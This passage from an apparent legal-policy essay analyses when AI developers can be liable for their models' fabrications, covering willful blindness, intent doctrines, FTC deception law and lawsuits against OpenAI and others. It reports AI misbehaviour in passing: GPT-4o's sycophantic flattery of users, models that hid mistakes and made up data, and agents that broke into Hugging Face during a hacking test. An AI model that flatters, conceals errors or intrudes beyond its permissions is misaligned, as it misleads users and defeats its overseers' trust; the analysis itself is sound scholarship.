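If the company cancels a study after bad early results, those results are evidence of what it believed and may make the willful blindness doctrine unnecessary. If 12 of the first 20 answers contain a fake case, the true rate is probably between 39% and 78%, so anyone who understands the results already knows that the problem is serious. If only three do, the true rate could plausibly be from 5% to 36%. A manager who stops the study at that point because she expects the full results to discredit the slogan is willfully blind. But companies also cancel studies for good reasons, such as a faulty test. Saving money would be a weak reason to cancel a study that takes only a day's work. A court could ask whether the company ran a better study instead and whether it kept advertising in the meantime.

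The company could also keep complaints away from the people able to confirm them. Suppose lawyers complain that the assistant gave them fake cases, and the customer support manager tells staff to apologise and close each complaint without forwarding it to the testers, who could look up the cases in minutes. One complaint might be a mistake, but fifty about different cases would make almost anyone think the assistant had a serious problem. The manager's instruction is also a deliberate action, so both requirements are probably satisfied. The support system's records would show when the instruction took effect and whether it covered other kinds of complaint. If the company had always kept messages from testers to protect customers' privacy, the instruction would be poor evidence of avoidance.

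Even so, a fraud claim over the slogan might fail if the support manager had no part in the advertising, because courts often look for the guilty state of mind in the people who made or approved a statement. Sarch would extend the law to let courts attribute the missing knowledge to the company itself when employees culpably keep their colleagues ignorant.

Finally, the company might split its teams so that nobody sees both the test results and the advertising. Companies divide work like this for ordinary reasons, such as protecting testers from marketers' pressure to produce better numbers. An innocent division satisfies neither requirement for willful blindness. But an executive is willfully blind if she strongly suspects that the results contradict the slogan, forbids the testers to share them, and then approves the slogan. The company is then responsible for her conduct under *respondeat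 superior*, without any need to combine what different employees knew.

It is hard to prove why she separated the teams. Simons describes a securities fraud case in which a trader told a potential recruit that he was "better off not knowing" where the trader's stock tips came from, in case the government ever asked. A colleague joked that the source was a man fixing a pothole. The appeals court treated the joke as evidence that the colleague was avoiding the truth. A message telling marketers they were better off not knowing the test results would be similarly damaging. Changing the permissions on the results database shortly before the launch would be too, unless the company had a good reason for it.

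### A developer that looks

A developer that measures its model's fabrication rate isn't willfully blind to that rate, because it has confirmed its suspicion. This is true whether it publishes the result or keeps it secret.

However, a developer can know its model's average error rate and still be willfully blind to the rate on a particular subject. Even if the invented company published its 2% average, an executive could be willfully blind if she strongly suspected that the rate was much higher for obscure law and stopped the testers from breaking the figure down by subject.

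The doctrine also gives developers less reason to avoid testing for fear of liability, since a developer that strongly suspects a problem and cancels the tests may be in no better legal position than one that ran them. But it covers only deliberate avoidance, so a developer that never thought to look for a problem may fall outside it.

Willful blindness to fabrication in general seems the wrong charge against the large developers that test for it and publish some of their results. A plaintiff would have to argue instead that the developer knew about the problem and did too little to fix it, or that it gave customers a better impression of its model than the results justified.

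## Leaving a known tendency unremedied

According to premise 3, a developer has a culpable state of mind if it knows that its model tends to produce falsehoods and leaves this tendency unremedied. Suppose the invented company's executives know that 60% of answers on obscure law contain a fake case, and they keep selling the assistant unchanged. If they have no good reason for this, they are at least reckless, which is often enough for fraud. But some courts also require an intent to deceive, and most people would hesitate to say that someone deceives others without meaning to.

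The company runs the assistant and charges for it, so it chooses each day to send out another 10,000 answers on obscure law. The executives therefore can't say that they merely failed to act. Whether the company intends to deceive anyone depends on why it keeps sending them.

### Aims and side effects

The English philosopher Jeremy Bentham distinguished two kinds of intention in *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789). A consequence is directly intentional if the prospect of it helped lead the person to act. It is obliquely intentional if the person thought it likely but it was no part of their reason for acting. Bentham's example is the death of King William II, whom Sir Walter Tyrrel shot while hunting. In one version of the story, Tyrrel aims at a stag, sees that he is just as likely to kill the king, and shoots anyway. The king's death is only obliquely intentional.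 In another, Tyrrel kills the king to rob the body, so the death is directly intentional even though he wanted only the loot.

English murder law has a narrower version of oblique intention. Woollin lost his temper and threw his three-month-old son onto a hard surface, killing him. The prosecution accepted that Woollin hadn't wanted to cause serious injury. The trial judge told jurors they could find intent if Woollin must have realised there was a "substantial risk" of it, and they convicted him of murder. In *Regina v. Woollin* (1998), the House of Lords reduced the conviction to manslaughter. Lord Steyn thought the judge's phrase blurred the line between intention and recklessness, and he endorsed a stricter test, under which "a result foreseen as virtually certain is an intended result". He accepted that a terrorist whose bomb kills a member of the bomb disposal team might not be guilty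 of murder under this test, but pointed out that manslaughter can also carry a life sentence. Someone can therefore be extremely culpable for a death without having intended it.

Steyn also said that "intent" needn't mean the same thing in every crime, so his test may not apply to deceit. If it did, it would be hard to use against the invented company. A lawyer who asks five questions about obscure law has a 99% chance of receiving at least one fake case, but a lawyer who checks a case and finds that it doesn't exist hasn't been deceived. If lawyers catch half of the fake cases, the chance that the lawyer will believe at least one is 83%, which is well short of virtual certainty. It is virtually certain that the company will deceive somebody today, but the same is true of any careful developer with enough customers.

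Defenders of the doctrine of double effect would say that someone can be certain of causing a harm without intending it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* explains that the doctrine sometimes permits people to cause a harm as a foreseen side effect of doing good, when it would be wrong to cause the same harm as a means. For example, a tactical bomber attacks a military target, knowing that the bombs will kill civilians nearby. A terror bomber kills the same number of civilians to break the enemy's morale. Both are equally certain that civilians will die, but only the terror bomber intends their deaths.

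This seems closer than Steyn's test to what people ordinarily mean by intending to deceive. The invented company would be glad if every fake case turned out to be real, just as the tactical bomber would be relieved to hear that the civilians had left. But the doctrine permits a harmful side effect only if the good is important enough to justify it, and plausible versions also require people to look for less harmful alternatives. A doctor can't treat kidney stones with a lethal dose of morphine and excuse the death as a side effect. The philosopher Michael Walzer argues that people who cause foreseen harm must accept some extra risk, or give up some benefit, to reduce it. A developer that relies on double effect to deny intent therefore still has to explain what it tried and what risk or loss it was willing to accept to reduce the harm.

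The doctrine also has trouble separating a means from a side effect that is very close to it. The company could say that it wanted the assistant to sound confident and merely foresaw that lawyers would believe its fake cases. Warren Quinn's version of double effect would make this excuse harder to use. For Quinn, the test is whether someone deliberately involves the victims in something because their involvement serves a purpose, even if the harm itself is useless. If the company needs lawyers to overrate the assistant so that they keep paying, their mistaken trust serves its purpose, although the fake cases don't.

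### When inaction is evidence of intent

Executives seldom write down that they want customers to be misled, so a court would usually have to infer intent from what the company did. Four conditions seem relevant:

- A fix was available.
- The fix cost little compared with the harm it would have prevented.
- The developer gained from the falsehoods, or from the confident tone that made people believe them.
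- Time passed after the warning, and the developer still did nothing.

Suppose a start-up could stop its model from inventing medical references by spending an afternoon on a lookup program. The engineer responsible puts the job on a list, then leaves, and nobody reads the list for a year. Nobody wanted the references to be fake. The delay is bad management, and perhaps recklessness if the managers knew how serious the problem was.

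Evidence that a fix was available and cheap, and that the developer delayed it, is still useful because it rules out some innocent explanations. A developer can't plead expense if the fix was cheap, or lack of time if it had a year. This evidence doesn't rule out incompetence, which is common enough in large companies that a court should take it seriously.

Gain is the only condition that points towards a motive, but it does so only if the gain was part of the reason for leaving the tendency unremedied. A hospital may earn more when patients catch infections and stay longer, but it doesn't follow that the hospital wants them infected. The gain must also come from people's false beliefs, because any company that skips a repair saves money. We can separate the two kinds of gain by asking whether the developer would accept a perfect fix that was free and withheld no sound answers. A developer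 that is only saving money would accept it, while one that profits from misplaced trust might refuse.

Another reason to insist on evidence of motive is that people are more likely to call a side effect intentional when they disapprove of it, as experiments by the philosopher Joshua Knobe suggest. The Stanford entry illustrates this with a runaway trolley that somebody diverts onto a track where it will kill a worker. If the diversion saves five people, the worker's death seems like a side effect, but if it saves a rare wildflower, we are tempted to say that the person meant to kill him. Jurors who dislike a developer's priorities could infer intent in the same way, especially if they hear mostly about how little the fix would have cost and how much harm was done.

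### Varying the cost and the motive

If the invented company declined every question on obscure law, it would prevent 6,000 fabrications a day but lose up to 4,000 sound answers. Suppose a sound answer saves a lawyer $50 of research, while a fake case costs $20 of wasted time if the lawyer catches it and $5,000 if it reaches a court. The company's best choice then depends on how many fake cases lawyers fail to catch.

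| | 1 in 100 fake cases reaches court | 1 in 1,000 reaches court |
|---|---|---|
| Average harm from a fake case | $70 | $25 |
| Daily harm from 6,000 fake cases | $419,000 | $150,000 |
| Daily value of 4,000 sound answers | $200,000 | $200,000 |
| Net daily benefit of declining | $219,000 | −$50,000 |

The break-even point is about 1 in 370. If the company honestly believes that a smaller share of the fake cases reaches court, it has a respectable reason to keep answering, even though it knows that most of these answers contain a fake case. Its executives would be more like the tactical bomber than the terror bomber, and might not even be reckless.

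That reason no longer applies if there is a cheaper fix. Checking the citations in these answers with another model would cost the company about $480 a day, a tiny fraction of the harm in either column. An executive who knows all this and rejects the check to save the money is plainly reckless. But she doesn't want anyone to believe a fake case is real, and she would use the check if it were free.

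Now suppose the company has a different motive. It looks up every citation in a legal database and puts a label beside any case it can't find. On obscure law, about 97% of the labels are correct. The labels don't hide any answers, so the company loses no sound ones. In a trial, 90% of subscribers renew if they don't see the labels, but only 84% renew if they do, so the company drops the labels.

The renewal rate may be lower because lawyers find the labels annoying, or because the labels showed them how often the assistant invents cases. The company could test this by showing a third group equally prominent labels with a harmless reminder about citation style. If that group also renews at 84%, the labels are probably just annoying. If it renews at 90%, some customers are staying because they don't know how unreliable the assistant is on obscure law.

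An executive who sees the second result and removes the labels to protect renewals intends to mislead lawyers. Their mistaken belief is now a means to her end, or in Bentham's terms a link in the chain, as the king's death was for the Tyrrel who wanted to rob him. Her intention is still fairly narrow, because she wants lawyers to overrate the assistant but would prefer that each case it cites were real. Her conduct is therefore much easier to describe as deception about the product than as 6,000 separate deceptions about the law.

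Premise 3 is therefore too broad. A developer that knows of a tendency and leaves it alone may be justified, careless or reckless. It has something like an intent to deceive only if it benefits from the false belief and that benefit helps explain why it did nothing.

### The GPT-4o update

An episode from April 2025 tests these conditions, although it concerned flattery more than fabrication. OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and the new version was noticeably sycophantic, flattering users and agreeing with them too readily. It told one user that their joke proposal for a café serving soggy cereal "has potential".

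OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes in unusual detail what went wrong. During training, OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Users sometimes favour agreeable answers, and OpenAI thinks the added reward, together with other changes, weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Before the launch, OpenAI's standard tests generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but none of its pre-release tests measured it. It launched the update because of the positive signals from users, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

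The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. By Sunday OpenAI could see that the model was misbehaving, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

*What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, adds evidence about motive. Four employees said that people who tried the update, known internally as HH, were more likely to return to ChatGPT daily. The rate at which users returned had become an important measure of success. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought HH validated users and prolonged conversations too readily, and it set up a Slack channel to discuss the problem. The warning sounds more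 specific here than in OpenAI's account.

OpenAI had a fix available, which was to keep the old version, and it gained from the behaviour that the team had warned about. But it withdrew HH within days. A company that wanted flattery for its own sake would probably have tried to keep a version that did so well in the A/B test. The withdrawal is only moderate evidence of good motives, because ChatGPT's most vocal users hated the update, and keeping it could also have hurt OpenAI's business. On the available evidence, launching HH looks careless or perhaps reckless, but not like a plan to mislead anyone.

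The version that replaced HH is a harder case. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI went back to a March update called GG, one of "the last couple of" updates that its chief executive, Sam Altman, had publicly called too sycophantic. OpenAI kept GG because it was better than earlier versions at maths, science and coding. GPT-4o remained the default until August, when OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5, which was less validating and pushed back against delusional thinking. So OpenAI knew of the tendency and left at least some of it in place for about three months. It also had earlier signs of trouble. In March, Altman had received strange emails from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had, and he had asked colleagues to look into the emails.

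If that account of OpenAI's reasons is right, GG's flattery was a side effect that the company accepted, rightly or not, for the sake of other abilities. OpenAI said the restored version had "more balanced responses". That was presumably true compared with HH, but users wouldn't have learned from it that Altman considered the restored version too flattering as well.

A flattering chatbot can palter, or mislead without fabricating anything, by choosing only the truths that support what the user already thinks. *Always-sycophantic chatbots deluded 50% of simulated users, MIT model finds* (Rijo, 2026) reports on a simulation in which limiting a chatbot to true statements made delusional spirals less common but didn't end them. A citation checker wouldn't prevent this kind of flattery, so a developer could reduce its model's fabrications while the model misled people just as effectively.

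The episode also showed that OpenAI had used its tests for hallucination and deception more to track progress than to block launches. It promised to treat hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as possible reasons to stop a release, even when A/B tests looked good. It also said it would add sycophancy tests, try some updates on volunteers first and explain known limitations when it announced a change. If OpenAI later released a model despite a bad hallucination result, it could no longer offer the excuse that nobody had thought of such results as a reason to wait.

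### Allegations of a commercial motive

Several lawsuits filed in 2026 allege that OpenAI chose the harmful behaviour for profit. Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) alleges that the company built GPT-4o to maximise engagement and knew the model was dangerous. The complaint quotes, as an admission, OpenAI's statement that the model's answers were "overly supportive but disingenuous". OpenAI made that statement in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), where it blamed the problem on having focused too much on short-term feedback. The quotation is good evidence that the answers were insincere in tone, but not that OpenAI wanted them to be.

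On 14 October 2026, eight state attorneys general filed separate but coordinated suits against OpenAI. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the states cite some models' sycophancy as evidence that OpenAI was manipulating users to increase engagement and build dependency. Florida had sued in June. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) attributes a long list of harms to OpenAI's drive to win the AI race, which it says the company pursued despite knowing ChatGPT's dangers. Apart from OpenAI's public statements, the complaint makes its allegations on "information and belief", which means the state hasn't yet had to prove them.

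A newly unredacted complaint against Character.AI, a service that lets people chat with AI characters, contains better evidence that the company was warned of a problem than that it had a motive for leaving the problem unfixed. *Character.ai chatbots encouraged self-harm, lawsuit alleges* (Oberoi, 2026) says a user emailed the company's help centre in March 2025 to report a chatbot that had mocked the user's mental health and encouraged suicide. If Kentucky's attorney general can prove this, the company had a specific warning. But it is hard to see what a company gains from a chatbot that abuses its customers, and Character.AI has since restricted minors' chats and added crisis tools. The case for a commercial motive is much stronger when customers enjoy the dangerous behaviour. The Decoder's *OpenAI kills the AI model users loved too much* makes this point about GPT-4o, whose habit of mirroring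 and encouraging people made it both popular and dangerous.

The most direct public evidence of motive comes from the New York Times investigation, though it concerns engagement rather than invented facts. In October 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" and told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users. He linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. The memo is evidence that OpenAI knew a safer model could lose it users. The investigation doesn't report that OpenAI then undid the safety changes to meet the target, which would be evidence that it preferred the less safe model. OpenAI did let customers choose a friendlier personality, but Altman said that it had first managed to "mitigate the serious mental health issues".

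### Not yet fixed, or preferred

Developers can fairly object that "unremedied" makes partial success look like doing nothing. If the invented company worked for a year and cut its fabrication rate on obscure law from 60% to 40%, it would still know that its model was producing 4,000 fake cases a day. OpenAI's safer GPT-5 also had a drawback, since some users found it colder and felt they had lost a friend. In *Walters*, evidence that OpenAI had made "industry-leading" efforts to reduce errors helped defeat the negligence claim. Such evidence also reasonably answers the charge that a developer doesn't care. It is a weaker answer to the charge that a developer prefers one profitable kind of error, because a company can work hard to lower its average error rate while leaving that kind alone.

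Openness about a problem is also some evidence against preference, because a developer that profits from users' ignorance of a fault has little reason to publicise it. *“Not solved”: OpenAI discloses six new model incidents* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in September 2026 OpenAI disclosed six cases in which its models had done things such as hiding mistakes and making up data. OpenAI also set out how it would report such cases in future. But a disclosure that only researchers read may leave most customers as ignorant as before, so its value as evidence depends on who was likely to see it.

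A court could learn more from which errors a developer chooses to fix. The hypothetical company's assistant sometimes invents a case and sometimes says it can find no suitable case when one exists. Lawyers quickly notice the second error and cancel their subscriptions, but they may never notice the first. Suppose the two errors are equally common and equally easy to reduce, and the company fixes the unhelpful replies within a month but leaves the invented cases for two years. It might only have been responding to complaints, as most companies do. That explanation fails if its own testers had reported both errors on the same day and an executive had asked which one was losing customers.

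## Deception without intent in consumer protection law

Regulators enforcing American consumer protection law mostly don't have to prove why a company left an error in place, or who at the company knew about it. Fraud requires scienter, a culpable state of mind, but Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" even when a company acts in good faith. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces Section 5, and state attorneys general enforce similar state laws.

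Premises 3 and 4, which concern the developer's state of mind, therefore matter much less in consumer protection law. Premise 1 still matters, because a company can deceive its customers only through what it says, does or leaves out.

### The FTC's three-part test

The FTC set out its test in its 1983 Policy Statement on Deception, which Consumer Finance Monitor's *FTC Takes Aim at AI Accuracy* (2026) summarises. A company's conduct is deceptive if it meets three conditions:

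1. The company makes a representation, leaves something out or follows a practice that is likely to mislead the consumer.
2. The consumer is behaving reasonably in the circumstances.
3. The matter is material, meaning that it is likely to affect what the consumer does or decides about a product or service.

As the advocacy group Free Press (2026) points out, the FTC doesn't have to show that anyone was deceived. Under the 1983 statement, misleading a significant minority of reasonable consumers is enough. If a company aims its advertising at a particular group, such as lawyers, the FTC considers how a reasonable member of that group would understand it.

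In *Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission’s Proposed Policy Statement*, Sayyed (2026) explains how the FTC determines what an advertisement claims. If an implied claim isn't clear from the advertisement itself, the FTC needs outside evidence, such as a survey. It presumes that express claims and claims about central features, such as performance or safety, are material. It does not pursue puffery, which is obvious exaggeration that ordinary customers don't take seriously.

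A company must also have a reasonable basis for the factual claims it makes about its product. This requirement is stricter than the law of fraud. The tramway directors in *Derry v Peek* escaped liability because they honestly believed their prospectus, but under a rule like the FTC's they would also have needed good grounds for believing it.

### The fake citation and the slogan

Suppose a lawyer on a free trial asks the invented company's assistant about obscure law, and it cites the nonexistent *Harlow v. Pike*. If the citation counts as the company's representation, it meets the first condition, because it is false and likely to mislead. It is less certain to meet the second, which requires that the customer act reasonably. Judges expect lawyers to check their citations, so a lawyer who cites the case in court without looking it up isn't acting reasonably. But it is reasonable for a lawyer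 to search for the case, even if that wastes half an hour.

Materiality is the most awkward condition because it concerns decisions about a product, and a fake case mainly affects the advice the lawyer gives a client. The lawyer might subscribe to the assistant because it seemed to have found a useful case, but the FTC would have to show that the citation was likely to lead to that decision.

Three advocacy groups, Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF (2026), argue that Section 5 covers what a company says about its product but not the content of a product that is itself speech. They point out that the FTC's earlier AI cases all concerned claims about what a product could do. If they are right, the fake citation is outside Section 5 unless it also conveys something about the assistant.

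The FTC would have a much stronger case against the slogan. "Citations you can trust" is an express claim about the product's main feature, so the FTC would presume that it is material. The company could reply that the slogan is puffery, and the words are rather vague on their own. But if the FTC surveyed 400 lawyers and 120 of them (30%) took the slogan to mean that the cited cases exist, whatever the subject, that would probably be a significant minority. The company's own tests show that this claim is false for most answers on obscure law.

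The company's division of labour wouldn't help it here, because it still made a performance claim without a reasonable basis, and the FTC could prove that without a forwarded email.

### The proposed statement on accuracy

In July 2026 the FTC proposed a *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems*, which would apply Section 5 to how developers train their models as well as how they advertise them. President Trump had directed the agency to explain how federal law affects state laws that require changes to the "truthful outputs of AI models". The commissioners voted 2-0 to publish the proposal for comment (FTC, 2026).

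The FTC thinks developers have told the public, explicitly or implicitly, that their systems aim for "the best output possible given technological and resource constraints". PPC Land's *FTC move could force Colorado to rewrite new AI bias law* (2026) reports that the evidence includes marketing for ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, which xAI calls a "truth-seeking AI companion". The FTC concludes from these claims that consumers reasonably expect a model to pursue the user's aims.

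The FTC doesn't think consumers expect perfection. In a passage quoted by Sayyed, it accepts that AI systems "purport to only strive for, rather than guarantee, complete accuracy". In another, quoted in IAPP's *A view from DC*, it states that users may expect a chatbot to balance accuracy against other aims, such as clarity and succinctness.

On the FTC's theory, a developer is likely to deceive people if it steers its model towards objectives they neither chose nor would expect, without telling them. The FTC's main example is a developer that secretly trains a model to distort factual answers to correct what it sees as "historical injustices". The developer's motive is irrelevant, even if it was to comply with a state law. Steptoe's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy Under State AI Laws* notes that the FTC also has in mind developers who respond to public pressure over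 politically sensitive answers.

Consumer Finance Monitor reports that, in the FTC's view, hallucinations that result from technological limitations don't raise Section 5 issues "in and of themselves", but a company may deceive consumers by misrepresenting how likely hallucinations are. Under this view, Section 5 would normally cover the invented company's slogan but not the fake citations.

But a fabrication can result from both technical limits and a design decision. If the hypothetical company chooses a more confident version of its assistant because that version keeps more subscribers, it has steered the assistant towards winning renewals and made it somewhat less accurate. Lawyers wouldn't expect this, and nobody has told them about it. The FTC's reasoning seems to cover this case, although its examples of wrongful steering are about ideology.

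Sayyed objects that the proposal is one-sided. It exempts undisclosed refusals to produce certain kinds of content and limits imposed for cybersecurity, although these also keep users from getting what they asked for. Sayyed would apply the principle to any undisclosed objective, but only with evidence that consumers expected something different and that the difference was material. Under that version, the FTC could act against a developer that made its model overconfident to increase sales, if it had that evidence.

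### How prominent a disclosure must be

A developer can avoid liability under the proposal by telling users what its model prioritises. Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026) explains that a disclosure in the terms of service may not be enough, and that a single notice may also be insufficient if later marketing obscures it and people still believe the system is designed to give the most accurate answer possible. The more a disclosure contradicts what users expect, the more "persistent and prominent" it has to be.

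The FTC wrote this standard for undisclosed steering, but the principle that fine print doesn't cure a misleading headline also applies to ordinary advertising. If the invented company prints "citations you can trust" on its home page and "may contain errors" at the bottom, many lawyers will remember only the promise. The warning is also too general, since it could describe a product that fails once in a million answers. A notice beside each answer on obscure law would avoid both problems.

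Disclaimers may protect a developer less under consumer protection law than they protected OpenAI in *Walters*, because a regulator can ask whether the warning corrected the impression created by the developer's own advertising.

The FTC doesn't appear to have finalised the statement. The Federal Register, the US government's official journal, still listed the notice as a proposal at the end of August 2026, a month after the comment deadline. Even a final version would only announce how the agency reads Section 5 and wouldn't create new legal duties.

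### Objections to the proposal

The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a research group in Washington, mainly objects to the FTC's treatment of state law. The FTC argues that federal law overrides state laws that require developers to deceive their customers, and it singles out Colorado's law on discrimination by AI systems. EPIC replies in *Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center* (2026) that only Congress can override state AI laws, and that Congress has tried and failed to do so.

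EPIC also argues against the FTC using the agency's own test. A reasonable consumer expects companies to obey the law, including laws against discrimination, so a developer that adjusts its model to comply isn't misleading anyone. This argument is persuasive when the consumer is applying for a loan or a job. It is less clear that a user who asks a factual question expects a state's discrimination law to affect the answer.

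Sayyed has a simpler reply to the FTC, which is that deception is a mismatch between what a company says and what its product does. A developer can therefore comply with both Colorado's law and the federal ban on deception if it tells its users that it has followed Colorado's law.

Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF argue that the proposal violates the First Amendment. They compare it to an agency announcing that newspapers claim to report the truth, and that any newspaper with an undisclosed ideological aim must either change its editing or print a prominent disclaimer. Courts would surely strike down such a policy. The groups think that a developer's choices about training are protected in much the same way as an editor's, and that the FTC's examples single out one side of a political argument.

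The groups don't think letting developers use a disclaimer solves the problem. The government can generally require businesses to disclose information that is "purely factual and uncontroversial", but this disclaimer would require a developer to say that it had put ideology ahead of accuracy, which is a contested judgment about itself. The groups accept that individual facts in an answer can be wrong, but they doubt that a language model as a whole can be called accurate or inaccurate, since most requests have no single correct answer.

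The First Amendment objection is strong against a regulator judging whether a model's account of a political dispute is fair, but much weaker in a case about the invented company's slogan. Whether *Harlow v. Pike* exists is a question of fact, and a newspaper that falsely advertised that three people had checked every article would have little basis for claiming censorship if a regulator told it to stop. The groups themselves describe the FTC's earlier cases about AI products as "meaningful consumer protection work". They suggest that tests of a model could serve as evidence for claims a developer has already chosen to make, which wouldn't force the developer to say anything new.

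The FTC and Sayyed also disagree about evidence. The FTC cites a figure that users accept AI outputs without further checking more than 90% of the time. Sayyed replies that this may show that people rely on the answers, but not what they believe about the model's training. Reliance is the main issue for claims about fabrication, though, because a misleading claim about how often answers are false is likely to do more damage if people seldom check them.

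Sayyed also wants the FTC to consider that competition may discourage deception when a product is cheap, bought often and easy to judge. AI services are cheap and people use them often, but a customer might take months to discover that an assistant invents legal cases.

### Cases about advertised accuracy

The clearest enforcement action over fabrication came from Texas. Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sold hospitals a generative AI system that summarised patients' conditions and treatment for staff. At least four major Texas hospitals were supplying it with patient data. The company advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 in 100,000. In September 2024 the Texas Attorney General's Office announced a settlement and alleged that this figure was probably inaccurate and might have deceived hospitals about the product's safety. Pieces denied breaking the law and said it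 had represented the rate accurately.

Texas didn't need to prove that anyone at Pieces knew the figure was wrong. The figure was also hard to support. To be 95% confident that the rate of severe errors is below 1 in 100,000, a company that checks a random sample needs to find none in about 300,000 summaries. If a clinician spent three minutes on each, that would take 15,000 hours, or more than seven years of full-time work. A company might have a more efficient method, but it would need to explain it.

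A company can also choose what counts as "severe". Suppose 1 in 1,000 of the invented company's fake cases reaches a court, and the company defines a "critical hallucination" as one that does. Only 20 of its million daily answers would count, so it could advertise a critical hallucination rate of 0.002% while 2% of its answers contained a fake case. If Pieces advertises such a measure, its settlement with Texas requires it to explain what the measure means and how it calculated it, or to hire an independent auditor to check its claims. Texas didn't impose a fine.

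The FTC has brought similar cases over other kinds of AI product. It alleged that Workado advertised a tool for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate, when independent tests on general text found it 53% accurate. According to the FTC, the underlying model was trained to handle only academic writing. This resembles the invented company's problem with obscure law, because an accuracy figure that holds for one kind of question can badly mislead customers who ask another. In its case against DoNotPay, which sold a "robot lawyer", the FTC alleged that the company had never tested whether the chatbot's work matched a human lawyer's. Both companies settled, so no court ruled on the allegations.

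In all three cases, the regulator could compare a claim with evidence about the product. It didn't need to decide whether a false output was itself a deceptive statement by the company, or work out which employee was to blame.

### The state suits against OpenAI

Florida brought a broader case on 1 June 2026, when it sued OpenAI and Sam Altman under the state's Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act, among other claims. The Florida Attorney General's Office alleges in *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI* that the company "knowingly released and aggressively marketed" ChatGPT while concealing serious risks and suppressing internal safety warnings. The alleged knowledge is mostly about danger rather than how often ChatGPT fabricates information.

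Two of the allegations relate more closely to false answers. Florida alleges that OpenAI actively downplayed dangerous errors, according to WUSF's *Florida sues OpenAI and CEO Sam Altman* (2026), and that it marketed ChatGPT as safe while the chatbot gave users dangerous medical advice, according to EPIC's *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026). Such advice may be false, but true advice can also be dangerous, for example if it omits a warning. To build a case like the one against Pieces from either allegation, Florida would have to identify what OpenAI told people about errors and show that it was misleading.

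Much of the complaint concerns safety and privacy rather than accuracy. Florida alleges that ChatGPT helped users plan killings, gave suicide instructions to children and collected minors' data without meaningful parental oversight. Accurate instructions would make the first two harms worse. These allegations may well show that OpenAI misrepresented ChatGPT's safety, but they wouldn't show that it misrepresented how often the chatbot was wrong. In September 2026 the attorney general asked for a temporary injunction, and Digital Policy Alert's *Florida Attorney General lawsuit against OpenAI and its chief executive officer* (2026) lists the request as still under deliberation.

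In October 2026, eight states filed coordinated suits alleging that OpenAI used sycophancy to manipulate users. The suits are partly about what ChatGPT tells people, because a sycophantic chatbot can falsely tell users that they are right. But even if the states prove the manipulation, that wouldn't establish that OpenAI had misstated how often ChatGPT fabricates information.

California's suit of 16 November 2026 against OpenAI is about security. The state alleges that inadequate safeguards made an attack by OpenAI's agents on another company foreseeable, according to the Los Angeles Times article *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*. In July, the agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test of their hacking abilities. Any harm to Hugging Face's users did not come from believing a false answer.

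The FTC's own investigation also seems to centre on safety. In October 2026 the agency confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law. CBS News reported that the agency wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies (*FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*). Axios later reported that it had also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. A subpoena is a demand for evidence, not an accusation. Still, the FTC could learn from documents about safeguards what a company knew about its models' errors, and compare that with the company's advertising.

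### Where knowledge still counts

A company's knowledge matters most when a regulator seeks money. The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first violation of Section 5. To get refunds for customers after an administrative order against a deceptive practice, it must satisfy a court that a reasonable person would have known the practice was dishonest or fraudulent. A company that never tested its assistant might dispute this, but that would be harder for a company whose head of marketing had received the 60% figure a week before the launch.

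Florida's statute has a lower threshold. The state can seek up to $10,000 for each wilful violation, and "wilful" includes cases where the company should have known that its conduct was deceptive. The hypothetical company could hardly defend itself by saying that its marketers hadn't asked the testers for their results.

Knowledge also affects whether executives pay personally. In FTC cases, courts generally order an executive to pay only if that person took part in the deception or could control it, and also knew of it, was recklessly indifferent to the truth, or was willfully blind, meaning that they strongly suspected the deception and avoided finding out. The Florida Attorney General's Office makes a similar claim in its complaint, accusing Altman of "reckless and willful conduct", but it still has to prove this.

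Omissions are the other area where a company's knowledge matters. The FTC can treat silence as deceptive when it makes a company's other claims misleading, as leaving out the 60% figure does with the slogan. Complete silence is harder to challenge as deceptive. In *International Harvester* (1984), the FTC considered a tractor maker that had known for years that hot fuel could spray from its tractors' tanks but hadn't warned farmers effectively. Because such accidents were very rare, the FTC decided that the company's silence wasn't deceptive, but it found the company's conduct unfair.

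A practice is unfair under Section 5 if it is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that benefits don't outweigh. This test doesn't require intent either. EPIC cites the FTC's case against Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain that the agency said had failed to test the accuracy of its facial recognition system. Under this approach, the invented company couldn't defend itself by saying it had never measured its fabrication rate. But it could argue that lawyers can avoid the injury by looking up each case, whereas shoppers could do less to avoid harm from Rite Aid's cameras.

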